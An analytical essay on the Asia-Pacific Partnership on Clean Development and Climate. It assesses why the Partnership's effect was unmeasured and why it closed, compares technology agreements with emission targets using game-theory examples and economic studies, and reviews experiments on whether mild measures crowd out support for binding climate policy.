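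Measuring the Partnership's effect would have required recording a plant's emissions before and after it took the experts' advice, then estimating what its owners would have done anyway. Steelmakers and power companies often buy more efficient equipment to cut energy costs, even without any climate policy. The Charter left members to assess their own progress and did not require either step. An Australian government study projected large savings by 2050, but it modelled the spread of technology and did not measure what the task forces had done.

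The Partnership may have produced savings that no one measured. A manager who heard about a heat-recovery system in 2008 might have bought one in 2012, after the Partnership had closed, and no project report would have recorded it. But the founders had promised results, and they did not set up a way to collect the evidence, even though they had seven governments and dozens of large companies to help.

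### What reviewers and participants thought

Atkinson, Castellas and Curnow conducted an independent review of the flagship projects in 2009. Yu quotes their conclusion that finding money to finish or expand them was a major barrier. Members most wanted to show off these projects, so money for the others is unlikely to have been easier to find.

Fujiwara's study, which the European Commission paid for, asked participants what they thought. Most valued the exchange of information and the contacts they made, and most found it helpful to learn about existing technologies. Besides the shortage of money, they complained of a limited ability to collect and manage data, which the Partnership had set out to improve. Yu reports that in the 2011 survey, 88% of respondents were willing to continue their successful projects without the Partnership, 71% planned to join similar activities, and 79% thought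 the European Union should take part in a similar initiative.

Yu gives these percentages without the number of respondents. If the same people answered all three questions, the three figures are only possible with at least 24 respondents. Even a large sample would have limits, because the respondents had chosen to take part in the Partnership, and companies that saw no value in it had less reason to join or stay. The respondents were also judging whether the meetings were useful to them, and a meeting can be very useful to an equipment maker looking for customers without lowering anyone's emissions.

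The 88% suggests that participants thought the projects worth continuing, which is to the Partnership's credit, but also that many of them felt able to carry on without it.

### Why it closed

The two leaders most closely identified with the Partnership had left office by early 2009. Howard lost the Australian election in November 2007, and Barack Obama succeeded Bush in January 2009. The committee met on Australia's Gold Coast that May, approved more projects and discussed the Partnership's future.

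METI says that Japan and the United States jointly proposed a replacement for the Asia-Pacific Partnership, the Global Superior Energy Performance Partnership, in July 2010. They did so at the first meeting of the Clean Energy Ministerial, a larger forum that the Obama administration had started. The Asia-Pacific Partnership closed in April 2011 with many projects unfinished. Its power, cement and steel task forces passed their work to the new body, whose steel group first met in Tokyo in March 2012. The steel group planned to meet about once a year, half as often as the old task force.

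According to Fujiwara, the seven governments concluded that the Partnership had succeeded and that similar initiatives could too. The steelmakers in the new group also called their old task force a success and wanted to build on it. But China did not join the new group, although three of the six steelworks the experts had inspected were Chinese. The American Iron and Steel Institute, which represents US steelmakers, hesitated to join. Honda and Ikawa report that the institute thought it unfair for companies to hand technology to their competitors and then buy emission credits from them, which would amount to a subsidy. It agreed to take part only after Japan's steel industry persuaded the Japanese government to ask the US government to intervene.

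Yu argues that the change of government in Washington contributed to the Partnership's closure, but that the main reasons were its weak results and narrow support. Companies gained too little to fight for it, environmental groups had no part in it, the European Union remained critical, and only Canada ever joined the original six countries. In Yu's view, a forum that governments and companies really valued would have survived a new president. Yu infers this from how the Partnership worked, and acknowledges that neither officials nor researchers had properly analysed why it ended.

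The timing suggests that the change of government mattered more than Yu allows. The Partnership had been short of money for years while its list of projects kept growing, so lack of money alone does not explain why it closed when it did. The new administration's main aim was a global agreement to follow Kyoto, and it had little reason to keep a forum that much of the world saw as Bush's way of avoiding one. The administration was still willing to cooperate on technology, as its new forum showed.

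Weak support better explains why so few people tried to save the Partnership, and which parts of it lasted. Japanese companies had made it the centre of their international work on climate change, according to METI. Japan's steel, cement and electricity industries met regularly to plan the move to the new body and persuade those who hesitated. The three task forces whose work moved there covered these same industries.

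## Can technology cooperation cut emissions without targets?

The Partnership had little money and kept no record of the emissions it saved, so its history doesn't show whether a better-funded version would have worked. Bush and Howard also claimed more generally that governments could bring emissions under control by making clean technology better and cheaper, without promising to limit emissions. Economists have examined this claim closely, and part of it is right.

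### Why governments should pay for technology

The usual economic remedy for pollution is to make polluters pay, through a tax or tradable permits. In theory this also produces the technology needed to cut emissions, because companies that pay for emissions will look for ways to avoid them. De Coninck and colleagues explain why making polluters pay probably won't be enough.

Companies do too little research because competitors copy their inventions and other inventors build on them, even where patents give some protection. Suppose a research project costs 100 and is worth 150 to society, but the company would collect only 80. The company drops the project, although society would have gained from it. Countries have the same problem when their research helps foreigners, and two countries may each pay for the same experiment when they could cooperate and share the cost.

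Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience. Rivals learn from some of that experience and can then make the product cheaply without paying for the expensive early years. Each company therefore has a reason to let someone else go first.

Long-term emissions limits also have a credibility problem. Research on a new kind of power station may take decades to earn a return, and it will earn one only if governments are still restricting emissions by then. A government can announce a strict limit for thirty years ahead, but companies know it cannot bind its successors. Two economists, Montgomery and Smith, argued on these grounds for policies centred on technology. If research makes clean energy cheap first, a strict limit becomes easier to believe in because it will cost less to keep.

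These arguments are stronger for climate change than for most pollution, because the necessary changes will take many decades and affect almost every industry. They are good reasons to spend public money on technology, but they don't show that governments can do without limits or prices on emissions.

### Why cheaper may not be cheap enough

Suppose coal power costs 5 cents a unit and does 3 cents' worth of climate damage, for a full cost of 8. Clean power costs 9, and research could bring that down to 7. If governments only fund the research, a power company compares 7 with 5 and burns coal. If they only charge 3 cents for the damage, it compares 9 with 8 and still burns coal. It builds the clean plant only if they do both. Economists have a general rule that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as there are market failures to correct.

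The example slightly understates the effect of emission charges, which encourage some research by themselves. *Fiddling while carbon burns* (Pezzey, Jotzo and Quiggin 2008) cites a review of the evidence by the economist David Popp, who concluded that earlier claims about this effect may have been too optimistic and that governments would have to support research as well. But he also thought that inventors would not make the necessary advances without some policy that made them profitable.

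Research might instead bring clean power down to 4 cents, in which case nobody would need to charge for the damage. Much of the disagreement about technology partnerships is about which technologies can do this. Carbon capture almost certainly can't, because a power station with the equipment costs more to build and run than the same station without it. Pezzey and colleagues point out that even if research cut the cost of carbon capture by four-fifths, capture would remain commercially unattractive as long as companies could release carbon dioxide for free. This was awkward for the Partnership, because carbon capture would have done more than any other technology to protect Australia's coal exports.

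Waiting for research also postpones most of the effort until prices fall, so countries miss cuts they could make cheaply with existing equipment. In theory, a cleaner technology can even leave the climate worse off. Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri (2011), in *"The Voracity Effect" and Climate Change*, modelled countries that respond to lower emissions per unit of output by raising their total emissions. This is a possibility in a model, not a forecast, but Bush's 2002 goal was so lenient because emissions per unit of output can likewise fall while total emissions rise.

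### What each kind of agreement can do

De Coninck and colleagues assessed sixteen existing and proposed technology-oriented agreements, and their verdict depends heavily on the type.

Knowledge-sharing agreements, such as the Partnership, are cheap and often good value despite their small effect on emissions. They work best when a technology is ready and inexpensive but something other than cost is holding it back. Methane to Markets, the programme Connaughton held up as a model, fits this description. The study found that the programme could have a significant effect, although its forecasts were optimistic. These agreements have tended not to bring in new research money for technologies still in development.

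Joint research does best in basic science, before companies have commercial interests to protect. Its funding can be fragile. In July 1980 the United States, Japan and Germany agreed to share the cost of a $1.5 billion plant for turning coal into liquid fuel. The Reagan administration cancelled it soon afterwards, when oil prices had stabilised and the project seemed less urgent. Even successful research may not cut emissions if nobody has a reason to adopt the results.

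Technology transfer can make a large difference if rich countries pay enough. Under the Montreal Protocol, donors pledged $2.1 billion between 1991 and 2005 to help developing countries replace chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The money worked well, but it came with binding commitments to phase those chemicals out, and cheap substitutes were available. De Coninck and colleagues thought a fund to cover the extra cost of cutting greenhouse gases in developing countries would have to be orders of magnitude larger.

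Only mandates, standards and large financial incentives seem capable of replacing emission targets, and then only industry by industry. These policies would usually cost more than a uniform price on emissions, because the government chooses the method and may choose badly. But they have a political advantage in industries exposed to foreign competition. A company that has to meet a standard pays for the equipment but not for its remaining emissions, so its prices rise less than they would under a tax.

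But negotiating a mandate may be no easier than negotiating a target. De Coninck, Bakker and colleagues (2007) designed and compared several hypothetical agreements in *Agreement on technology?*. One, under which China, India and the European Union would modernise their ammonia plants, was cheap and politically feasible but would cut emissions by only a limited amount. Another would require carbon capture at half or all of the new power stations in the United States, the European Union, Russia, China and India. It could make large cuts, but at a high cost. Governments might reject it because of that cost or welcome it because it suited their fossil fuel industries.

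### Free-riding and tipping points

Advocates of technology agreements also argue that emission treaties fail because countries do better by staying out, and that a technology treaty might avoid this problem.

Suppose ten identical countries can each make an emissions cut that costs 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten do it, each gains 10 and pays 3.5, which leaves 6.5. But a country that drops out saves 3.5 and loses only 1, so it is better off whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, no country makes the cut and each ends up with 0 instead of 6.5.

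A treaty would attract only four of the ten countries. With four members, each gains 4 and pays 3.5. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, so each has a reason to stay. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining but 4 by staying out, because the other four would carry on without it. The ten countries together therefore gain 26 instead of a possible 65. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argued that stricter limits than Kyoto's would not make a new treaty more effective unless it could also enforce participation and compliance.

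Switching to a clean technology may be the same game or a different one, depending on whether its cost changes as more countries use it. The two tables here simplify a model that Barrett uses in *Getting to Zero* to compare the two cases. Each shows the net gain to one of the ten countries. In the first, the new technology costs 3.5 more than the old one, however many countries use it.

| Other countries that have switched | Gain from switching | Gain from not switching |
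|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

A country always does better by not switching, so adoption never spreads. In the second table, the extra cost starts at 3.5 but falls by 0.5 each time another country switches, because factories get bigger and manufacturers gain experience.

| Other countries that have switched | Gain from switching | Gain from not switching |
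|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 |

If ten countries are each deciding whether to switch to a new technology, and a country gains by switching only after six others have, all ten could wait forever out of caution. A treaty can fix this by taking effect only when six countries have joined, so that no member risks switching alone. The other four then gain by switching too, and no penalty is needed to force them.

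Something like this happened with oil tankers. An early treaty restricted the oil that ships could discharge at sea, but left enforcement to the countries where the ships were registered, which mostly did not suffer the pollution. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, but only after the United States threatened to set its own standards and shut out ships that did not meet them. All the major ports came to demand the separate tanks, so shipowners had little choice but to install them. The 1978 agreement set no limit on any country's total pollution, but it was binding.

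It is less clear how many climate technologies have a tipping point. De Coninck and colleagues call Barrett's hopes for them "highly speculative", because governments would have to set standards for a very wide range of products. A technology that always costs extra, such as carbon capture, is very unlikely to have a tipping point. Barrett himself concluded in 2006 that treaties generally could not do better by concentrating on breakthrough technologies, except where a technology becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it.

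In *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) changed one of Barrett's assumptions and reached a more hopeful answer. They let the cost of the new technology fall as countries spent more on research, whereas Barrett had kept it fixed.

The worked example has 20 countries, and each adoption gives every country a benefit of 1. Acting separately, the countries may spend a total of 225 on research, just enough to lower the cost of adoption to 1 per country. All 20 then adopt the technology, and each has a net gain of 7.75. A coalition of 16 can do better by spending only 60 on research and accepting an adoption cost of 3.75. Each member receives benefits of 16, pays 3.75 towards the research and 3.75 to adopt, and has a net gain of 8.5. The four outsiders pay nothing and gain 16 each. Members stay because,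 if one left, the other 15 would do better to disband, and every country would return to a net gain of 7.75. Without this fallback, the largest stable coalition would have ten members, each with a net gain of only about 0.5.

So a technology treaty could hold together 16 countries out of 20, far more than most models of emission treaties predict. But the countries must expect each other to fund the research if the treaty fails, and in another possible outcome of the model, nobody funds any. The 16 members must also keep their promise to adopt the technology. Once the research is finished, adoption costs a country 3.75 and earns it only 1, so each would prefer to leave and let the others adopt. Hoel and de Zeeuw point out, in discussing a similar case, that membership has to stay binding after the research is done. Their treaty therefore imposes obligations even without emission targets, whereas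 the Partnership imposed no obligations.

The models discussed so far use invented numbers. *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol* (Carraro and Buchner, 2004) tested the idea in a model of the world economy and found that countries were more likely to sustain an agreement on developing and spreading technology than one on cutting emissions. But without any commitment on emissions, technological cooperation might not reduce greenhouse gases enough. A likely reason is economic growth. In a similar model described in *Beyond Kyoto* (Buchner and Carraro, 2004), research lowers emissions per unit of output but also makes the economy grow, which offsets some of the saving.

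De Coninck and colleagues cite the technology study for a less encouraging result, that research cooperation does little to bring more countries into a climate agreement. The two readings are compatible because an agreement that requires little can be easy to keep but may give countries little incentive to accept something harder.

### The Australian projections

The Partnership's supporters had their own model, which Brian Fisher's team at ABARE, the Australian government's research bureau for agriculture and resources, used to estimate what the Partnership's technologies could achieve by 2050. Ford, Matysek and colleagues presented the results in *Perspectives on international climate policy* at a conference in Sydney in February 2006, a month after the Partnership's ministers met there.

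In the team's most favourable case, the world's emissions in 2050 were 23% lower than they would have been with no new action, but still more than double their 2001 level. With no new policy, the team projected that emissions would rise from the equivalent of 8.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2001 to 22.8 billion in 2050, about 2.6 times as much. A 23% cut would leave about 17.6 billion.

For comparison, Pezzey and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. It estimated that holding greenhouse gases at about twice their pre-industrial level would require cutting global emissions to 25% below then-current levels by 2050. Emissions in the ABARE case were 23% below a path that was still climbing steeply. The ABARE team acknowledged that emissions rose well above 2001 levels in every scenario, and that stabilising greenhouse gases at a low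 level would take "major policy interventions" at significant cost.

The 23% also depended on generous assumptions:

- From 2006, the six members would develop and share more efficient technology for power stations, transport and heavy industry, and the rest of the world would take it up too.
- From 2015, every new coal or gas power station in the United States, Australia and Japan would capture its carbon dioxide. China, India and South Korea would follow from 2020.
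- By 2050, renewable electricity other than hydropower would cost 20% less than it otherwise would have.

The team assumed that these changes would happen and calculated their effect, without testing whether a voluntary partnership would bring them about. Carbon capture provided about 22% of the total savings, and the paper refers to its "forced introduction". A rule that covers every new power station is a technology mandate. The Partnership never set one, and it closed four years before the first of these requirements was supposed to begin.

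Ford and colleagues compared their results with a scenario they called "Kyoto forever", in which the treaty's members kept their first targets until 2050 and no other country ever accepted one. That reduced emissions by only 4%, because developing countries would be producing about 70% of the total by then. This was a fair warning about a treaty that left out China, India and the United States, but a lopsided comparison between the two approaches. It assumed that China and India would voluntarily install expensive equipment under technology cooperation, but do nothing for half a century under the treaty.

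Pezzey and colleagues similarly complained that the policies of the Australian government and the Partnership relied on unrealistic assumptions about what voluntary cooperation could achieve without adequate funding or mandatory measures. They also objected to treating technology and Kyoto as the only two choices, since a government could combine research funding with a price on emissions. They agreed that Kyoto fell far short and wanted substantial public support for technology, but they doubted that governments were good at choosing which technologies to back, and cited the American supersonic airliner as one failure. A price on emissions lets companies find the cheapest cuts themselves. Howard partly came round to this view in June 2007, when he accepted a recommendation that Australia set up emissions trading by 2012.

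### Solar panels and batteries

Emission limits and prices have also had modest results. Barrett cites one estimate that the European Union's trading system reduced emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016, and another that Kyoto cut domestic emissions in the industrialised countries by 7% but had "at best no effect" on the world total after accounting for changes in trade. Over the same years solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper, and Barrett quotes the International Energy Agency's statement that solar power is becoming the cheapest way to generate electricity in most of the world. In terms of the earlier example, solar power has been moving from 9 cents towards 4.

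Solar power is the best available evidence for the technological approach. Pezzey and colleagues were right about carbon capture, but solar shows that some clean technologies can become cheap enough to compete without a charge on pollution. The ABARE team was optimistic about technology, yet it expected that without new policies, renewables other than hydropower would still supply only a small share of the world's electricity in 2050.

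Barrett cites an estimate by Kavlak and colleagues that public and private research accounts for 59% of the fall in the cost of solar panels, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. Research was particularly important in the early years. It has the largest share, but that share includes work that companies paid for because they expected to sell panels. Economies of scale depend on sales even more directly, and most of those sales needed government support while solar power still cost more than coal power.

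In Europe, part of that support came with national targets for renewable energy. A European Union directive of 2001 aimed to raise the renewable share of electricity from about 14% in 1997 to 21% by 2010, and gave each country its own goal. There were no automatic penalties, but the European Commission could make the goals mandatory for a country that seemed likely to miss them. Every member state adopted a policy in response, some by guaranteeing a price for renewable power and others by requiring a set amount of it and letting companies trade certificates. De Coninck and colleagues expected the directive to increase the use of wind power in particular, as seemed to have happened in Germany. The Commission estimated that renewables would reach 10% of all energy, short of Europe's 12% goal but still more than without the policy.

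Norway's support for electric cars shows how much an early adopter may have to pay. Barrett puts the cost at about €1,370 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, which is extremely expensive as a way of cutting Norway's emissions. The spending makes more sense if the early sales helped lower battery prices for everyone else, which is how Barrett's model treats a country that switches first. The figure does not show how much of the later fall in battery prices Norway's buyers caused.

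Solar power became cheap through the combined efforts of several countries, as Barrett notes, citing the energy scholar Gregory Nemet. This did not require a worldwide cap on emissions, but it took much more than the Partnership offered, including years of research funding and policies that gave manufacturers customers. It also does not prove that emission targets were unnecessary. The European Community had a Kyoto limit as well as its renewables policy, so it is hard to say how much it would have spent on renewables without the limit.

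Clean options may remain more expensive in other industries. Barrett's examples include synthetic fuel for aircraft, ammonia for ships and hydrogen for making steel. He proposes separate international agreements for such industries, with technical standards and joint research to bring costs down. If research makes the clean option cheaper, companies will want it anyway. Otherwise, someone will have to require it or pay the difference, because an airline that buys synthetic fuel, for example, pays more for the same flight.

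## How could a voluntary partnership reduce demand for a binding treaty?

Some industries will probably cut their emissions only if a government requires or pays them to. A technology partnership that made governments less willing to do either could leave the climate worse off, even if all its projects succeeded. It could also make governments more willing, and the same partnership can have both effects at once.

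### How a partnership can weaken the pressure

A partnership gives a government that has refused a treaty an answer to its critics. An alternative plan is easier to defend than doing nothing, particularly when other governments have joined it. Bush had been promising "a better approach" since 2002, and from July 2005 he could point to one that included China and India.

A voluntary partnership can also persuade voters that governments are already dealing with climate change. Few people read a charter to check whether it contains targets. Someone who hears on the news that six governments have agreed to develop clean technology together may reasonably conclude that they are addressing the problem, and turn their attention to other issues.

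A partnership also takes up money and officials' time. Each member of the Asia-Pacific Partnership sent two senior officials to each of eight task forces, or 16 people if nobody sat on two. This was probably a minor burden for the members, which were large countries, though it could be a serious one for a small environment ministry. The engineers and energy officials would not otherwise have been negotiating emission targets. The $200 million that the seven governments committed was also too little to have displaced much other spending.

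Industry may prefer a voluntary partnership to treaty negotiations. In the Partnership, companies took part as the equals of governments, environmental campaigners seem to have been absent from the committees, and any member could block a decision. A company that expects regulation has good reason to want the discussion held there, and to argue that governments should wait for the results before adopting stricter measures.

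### How it can strengthen the pressure

Bush and Howard both objected that Kyoto would be expensive and eliminate jobs. If a partnership makes clean technology cheaper, a binding limit costs less to meet, and by their own reasoning that should have made them more willing to accept one.

Shared data can also help members set binding standards. Any of them could have based one on the steel task force's common measure of efficiency, although none did.

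Trust matters because governments hesitate to restrict their own industries while foreign competitors do nothing. Voters seem to share this reluctance. In a survey experiment on carbon taxes in Japan, Beiser-McGrath, Bernauer and colleagues (2021, *Understanding public support for domestic contributions to global collective goods*) found that a lack of cooperation from other countries reduced support for a domestic tax, although a well-designed tax could soften the effect. Regular meetings and factory visits might reassure people that other countries are acting, or confirm that they are not.

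A partnership can also give companies an interest in stricter rules. A firm that makes heat-recovery systems will sell more of them if every steelworks must install one, and a steelmaker that has already bought one would like its competitors to bear the same expense. But this depends on companies making or buying the equipment. Most of the Partnership's projects provided training and information, so it probably gave few companies this interest. Japan's steelmakers were already efficient and already wanted their foreign rivals to face the same rules.

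The harmful effects can also arrive much sooner than the helpful ones. A government can cite a partnership on the day it is announced, but lower costs and new industries take years. The Partnership's founders announced it four months before the Montreal talks on what should follow Kyoto's first targets, and had set up no task forces when those talks began.

### When would a government change its decision?

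Suppose a government weighs a treaty's cost to the country against its benefit, and also considers the political price of refusing, such as lost votes and criticism from allies. It ratifies if

cost − benefit < price of refusing

The left-hand side is the country's net loss from the treaty. Here is the same government in three situations, with invented numbers:

| Situation | Benefit | Cost | Net loss | Price of refusing | Decision |
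|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partnership | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 | Ratifies |
| Partnership quiets critics | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Refuses |
| Partnership also lowers costs | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | Ratifies |

The second row is a case of displacement, since the government would have ratified the treaty if the partnership had not existed. In the third row the partnership provides the same excuse for not ratifying, but the government no longer needs one because the treaty's cost has fallen to 6. Any cost below 9 would have had the same effect.

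The partnership changed the decision only because the government was already close to refusing. If the penalty for refusing had been 4, the government would have refused without any partnership. If it had been 20, a drop of 3 would have made no difference. The United States in 2005 resembles the first case, since Bush had rejected Kyoto four years earlier and had already borne whatever penalty there was. Displacement is more likely in a country whose government is undecided or is about to negotiate a new target.

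Governments also bargain over how strict a treaty should be. If a government gets a benefit of 4 from joining and faces a penalty of 8 for staying out, it will accept any treaty that costs it less than 12. If the partnership reduces the penalty to 5, that limit falls to 9. Other countries that need the government's signature may then weaken the treaty to get it, so the government ratifies even though the partnership has displaced a deeper commitment. Lower costs can also reverse this effect. If emissions cuts that used to cost 10 now cost 6, the government can spend 9 on cuts that used to cost 15, and the treaty can be stricter than it would have been without the partnership.

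Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Researchers have studied one part of the consequences of refusing a treaty, which is whether people demand less from their government once they hear about a milder effort to solve the same problem.

### Energy saving at home

Much of this research is about household habits. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel, 2017) reports experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. Werfel asked some of them, chosen at random, to tick off on a checklist what they did to save energy. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax, which Werfel attributes to a sense that enough progress had been made. Because the choice was random, both groups should have had similar habits, so the difference came from thinking about energy saving rather than doing it.

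A New Zealand experiment, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy*, found something similar among 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", which are small rural properties. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste for the climate, according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, and this lowered their support for climate policy in farming. It was less likely to lower their support for policies to protect wildlife, which suggests that people treated their own efforts as a substitute for government action on the same problem, rather than tiring of environmental demands in general.

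Other researchers have found that crowding out depends heavily on how they ask the question. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, suspected that Werfel's checklist had contributed to his result, because ticking off chores encourages people to feel that they have done their share. Their first experiment used answers from 3,182 people in the eastern and midwestern United States. One group ticked off energy-saving habits on a list of 13. A second group did the same and then wrote a sentence or two about how those habits related to their values, while a third group did neither.

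Everyone then read about a carbon tax of $50 a tonne in their own state and rated it on a seven-point scale. Half the descriptions said that individuals would pay, at about $60 a month for the average consumer, and half said that polluting industries would. The researchers had planned for a sample large enough to detect differences as small as about 0.18 standard deviations.

Across two studies, Sparkman and colleagues found that thinking about their own habits rarely reduced people's support for the tax. Support fell only when individuals would bear the cost and people had not connected their habits to their values. When people made that connection, their support rose, even for a tax they would pay themselves.

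Karine Lacroix and colleagues got a similar result from three surveys of 5,935 American adults in 2021 and 2022. The Institute for Public Relations summarises their work in *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*. Reminding people of what they had already done for the climate made them more likely to think they had done enough, but it did not make them less willing to take part in collective action. It also increased their support for a carbon tax on companies. People can apparently feel they have done their share and still want others to do more.

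Surveys without an experiment are less useful here. People with greener habits also tend to support climate policy, but Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg (2021) found that this link weakened or disappeared once they accounted for how much people cared about the environment. They concluded that governments can encourage both without worrying that one will impede the other. That may be too confident, because the same people favour both, which could easily hide a small crowding-out effect.

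Raimi's 2021 review, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, recommends presenting household actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. The more recent *Do Personal Emission Reduction Choices Influence Climate Policy Support?*, by a Swiss team, describes an experiment in which people make choices about their emissions. The team considers this a more valid test than earlier ones.

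Household action sometimes reduces support for climate policy, mainly when people who already feel they are doing their part see the policy as a further charge on them. Bush presented Kyoto in much the same way when he objected to its cost.

### A mild policy and a carbon tax

Technology partnerships are government actions, so experiments on mild government policies are a closer comparison. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularize "nudges", complained in 2017 that the only reference he had seen for the claim that they crowd out stronger policies was a newspaper opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they decided to test the claim after reading Thaler's complaint.

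A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding or taxing the alternatives. The nudge in these experiments would have signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first three experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments, the researchers mainly varied which policy people decided on first. The figures below show the percentage who supported the carbon tax.

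| Participants and conditions | Number | Tax alone or first | Nudge also offered, or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 201 | 70 | 55 |
| Repeat with new participants | 401 | 72 | 63 |
| Description stressing higher prices | 399 | 46 | 38 |
| Same description, new participants | 402 | 45 | 26 |
| Same description, but a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44 | 44 |
| Tax or nudge decided first | 409 | 61 | 43 |
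| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76 | 59 |
| Later test of order | 379 | 70 | 60 |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons involving a climate nudge. Three of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, but the combined effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but clear. The pension nudge had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. They could have chosen both, but many who would otherwise have supported the tax did not support it.

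Offering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed around 86% in the experiment that tested this directly. But having the nudge available reduced support for the tax, even among people who thought the tax was more effective, so the result wasn't just a misunderstanding about which policy would work better. Over half of the policy school's graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the same effect appeared when the researchers looked at this group alone.

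Either of two pieces of information removed the effect. In the last experiment, 60% supported the tax after deciding on the nudge. Support was 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and 73% when they said instead that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither piece of information made the nudge noticeably less popular.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants both a technology partnership and a treaty. Officials could present the partnership as useful but small, and voters might like it just as much. A government using the partnership to justify refusing the treaty has the opposite incentive, and would prefer to call it "superior to the Kyoto Protocol", as Howard did.

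### Voluntary rules for business

Companies can try to prevent regulation by restraining themselves first. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance of a strict rule that would cost it 100, so its expected cost is 60. If a voluntary programme costs 20 and reduces the chance of the rule to 20%, the expected cost falls to 40 (20 for the programme plus 20% of 100). The company gains even if it doesn't care about the environment. The public gets a modest improvement now, but the larger improvement from the strict rule becomes much less likely.

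Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached through Audubon, an American conservation group. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

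Activists with limited time may sensibly turn from an industry with a voluntary programme to one that is doing nothing, because such a programme can be a real improvement. The result for activists is still the most surprising, since they might be expected to see through a public relations exercise. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra suggests that companies use these programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that regulation is unnecessary.

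The strategy also has limits, because one company's efforts satisfy critics less than a whole industry's do, and each company would rather leave the expense to its competitors. If the same holds for countries, a partnership of nearly all the large emitters would relieve more pressure for a treaty than a small one would. The Asia-Pacific Partnership never included the European Union, whose officials continued to criticise it.

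Pre-empting a rule is not always bad for the public. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the contest between companies, activists and a regulator, and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. The saving could be worth the delay if the voluntary programme does most of what the rule would have done. Delay is more harmful in climate policy, because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and later cuts do not undo the warming caused in the meantime.

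### From survey answers to treaties

These experiments show that a mild measure can reduce support for a stronger one. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect on treaties.

Participants read about both policies and answered within minutes. Very few voters would have known as much about the Partnership, and it couldn't reassure people who had never heard of it. Those who did hear of it also heard environmental groups object, from the first day, that it set no limits on pollution. In the carbon tax experiment, a milder version of this criticism removed the effect.

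A drop in public support also may not change a government's decision. In the first carbon tax experiment, a majority still supported the tax once the nudge was available. Losing ten or fifteen points of support makes little difference when a treaty is as far short of votes as Kyoto was in the US Senate, but it could matter a good deal in a country like Canada or Japan, where the government might decide either way.

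Domestic policies also differ from treaties, which are difficult because each country's choice depends on what the others do. The Japanese experiment on carbon taxes suggests that voters care what other countries do. A partnership with China could raise support for a binding target in Japan by showing that China was making an effort, or lower it by showing that countries could take part without accepting one. We can't tell from the nudge or business experiments which effect would be larger.

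But a small number of officials negotiate treaties, under pressure from fairly small groups of campaigners and companies, so the experiments on officials, activists and policy graduates are more relevant than those on the general public. An environment minister who has just helped launch a partnership has even more reason than a survey participant to believe it will work.

### Institutions designed not to deliver

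The mechanisms described so far can work even if everyone involved is sincere. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, went further in 2020, arguing that governments sometimes create "empty institutions" that they deliberately design not to deliver. They give the new body a name, a budget and regular meetings, but no power to make policy or carry it out.

On the Ecopolitics Podcast, Dimitrov explained that governments with an empty institution can answer calls for a real policy by saying they have already established something and need nothing else. The institution helps to "neutralize any political pressures" for meaningful policy and makes collective inaction look legitimate. In the ratification example, an empty institution makes refusing less politically damaging without making the treaty less burdensome, so the government refuses.

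One of Dimitrov's main examples is the UN Forum on Forests. Governments set it up in 2000, after years of talks had failed to produce a forest treaty. It could discuss forests and make recommendations but not impose obligations. Dimitrov also draws on his own observation of environmental negotiations and on delegates' comments about them, which are better evidence of motive than a charter.

The treaty talks failed before the forum was created, so the forum can't have caused that failure. At most, it made governments less likely to try again. The same is true of the Partnership, which came after the United States and Australia refused to ratify Kyoto.

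The Partnership fits Dimitrov's description in several ways. It had no fund of its own and no outside checks, and its founders deliberately left out targets. But they could have wanted to avoid targets and still wanted the Partnership to achieve something. Bush asked Congress to fund it, and Connaughton was still pressing senators for the money months later. An official who wanted an empty institution would not have needed to do this, unless the funding request was also for show.

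Governments can also have innocent reasons to create a weak body. In *Low-Cost Institutions*, Abbott and Faude (2020) ask why governments created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, when they already had the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the OECD. An informal body is quick to set up and easy to change, and governments can try it without giving up much control. In 2009 they turned the forum into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader role. When it is founded, a body created for these reasons can look identical to an empty one, with the same short charter and lack of powers.

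A group's intentions are harder still to establish when its members joined for different reasons. Even if officials in Washington and Canberra wanted to reduce the pressure for binding targets, the other governments may have joined in good faith.

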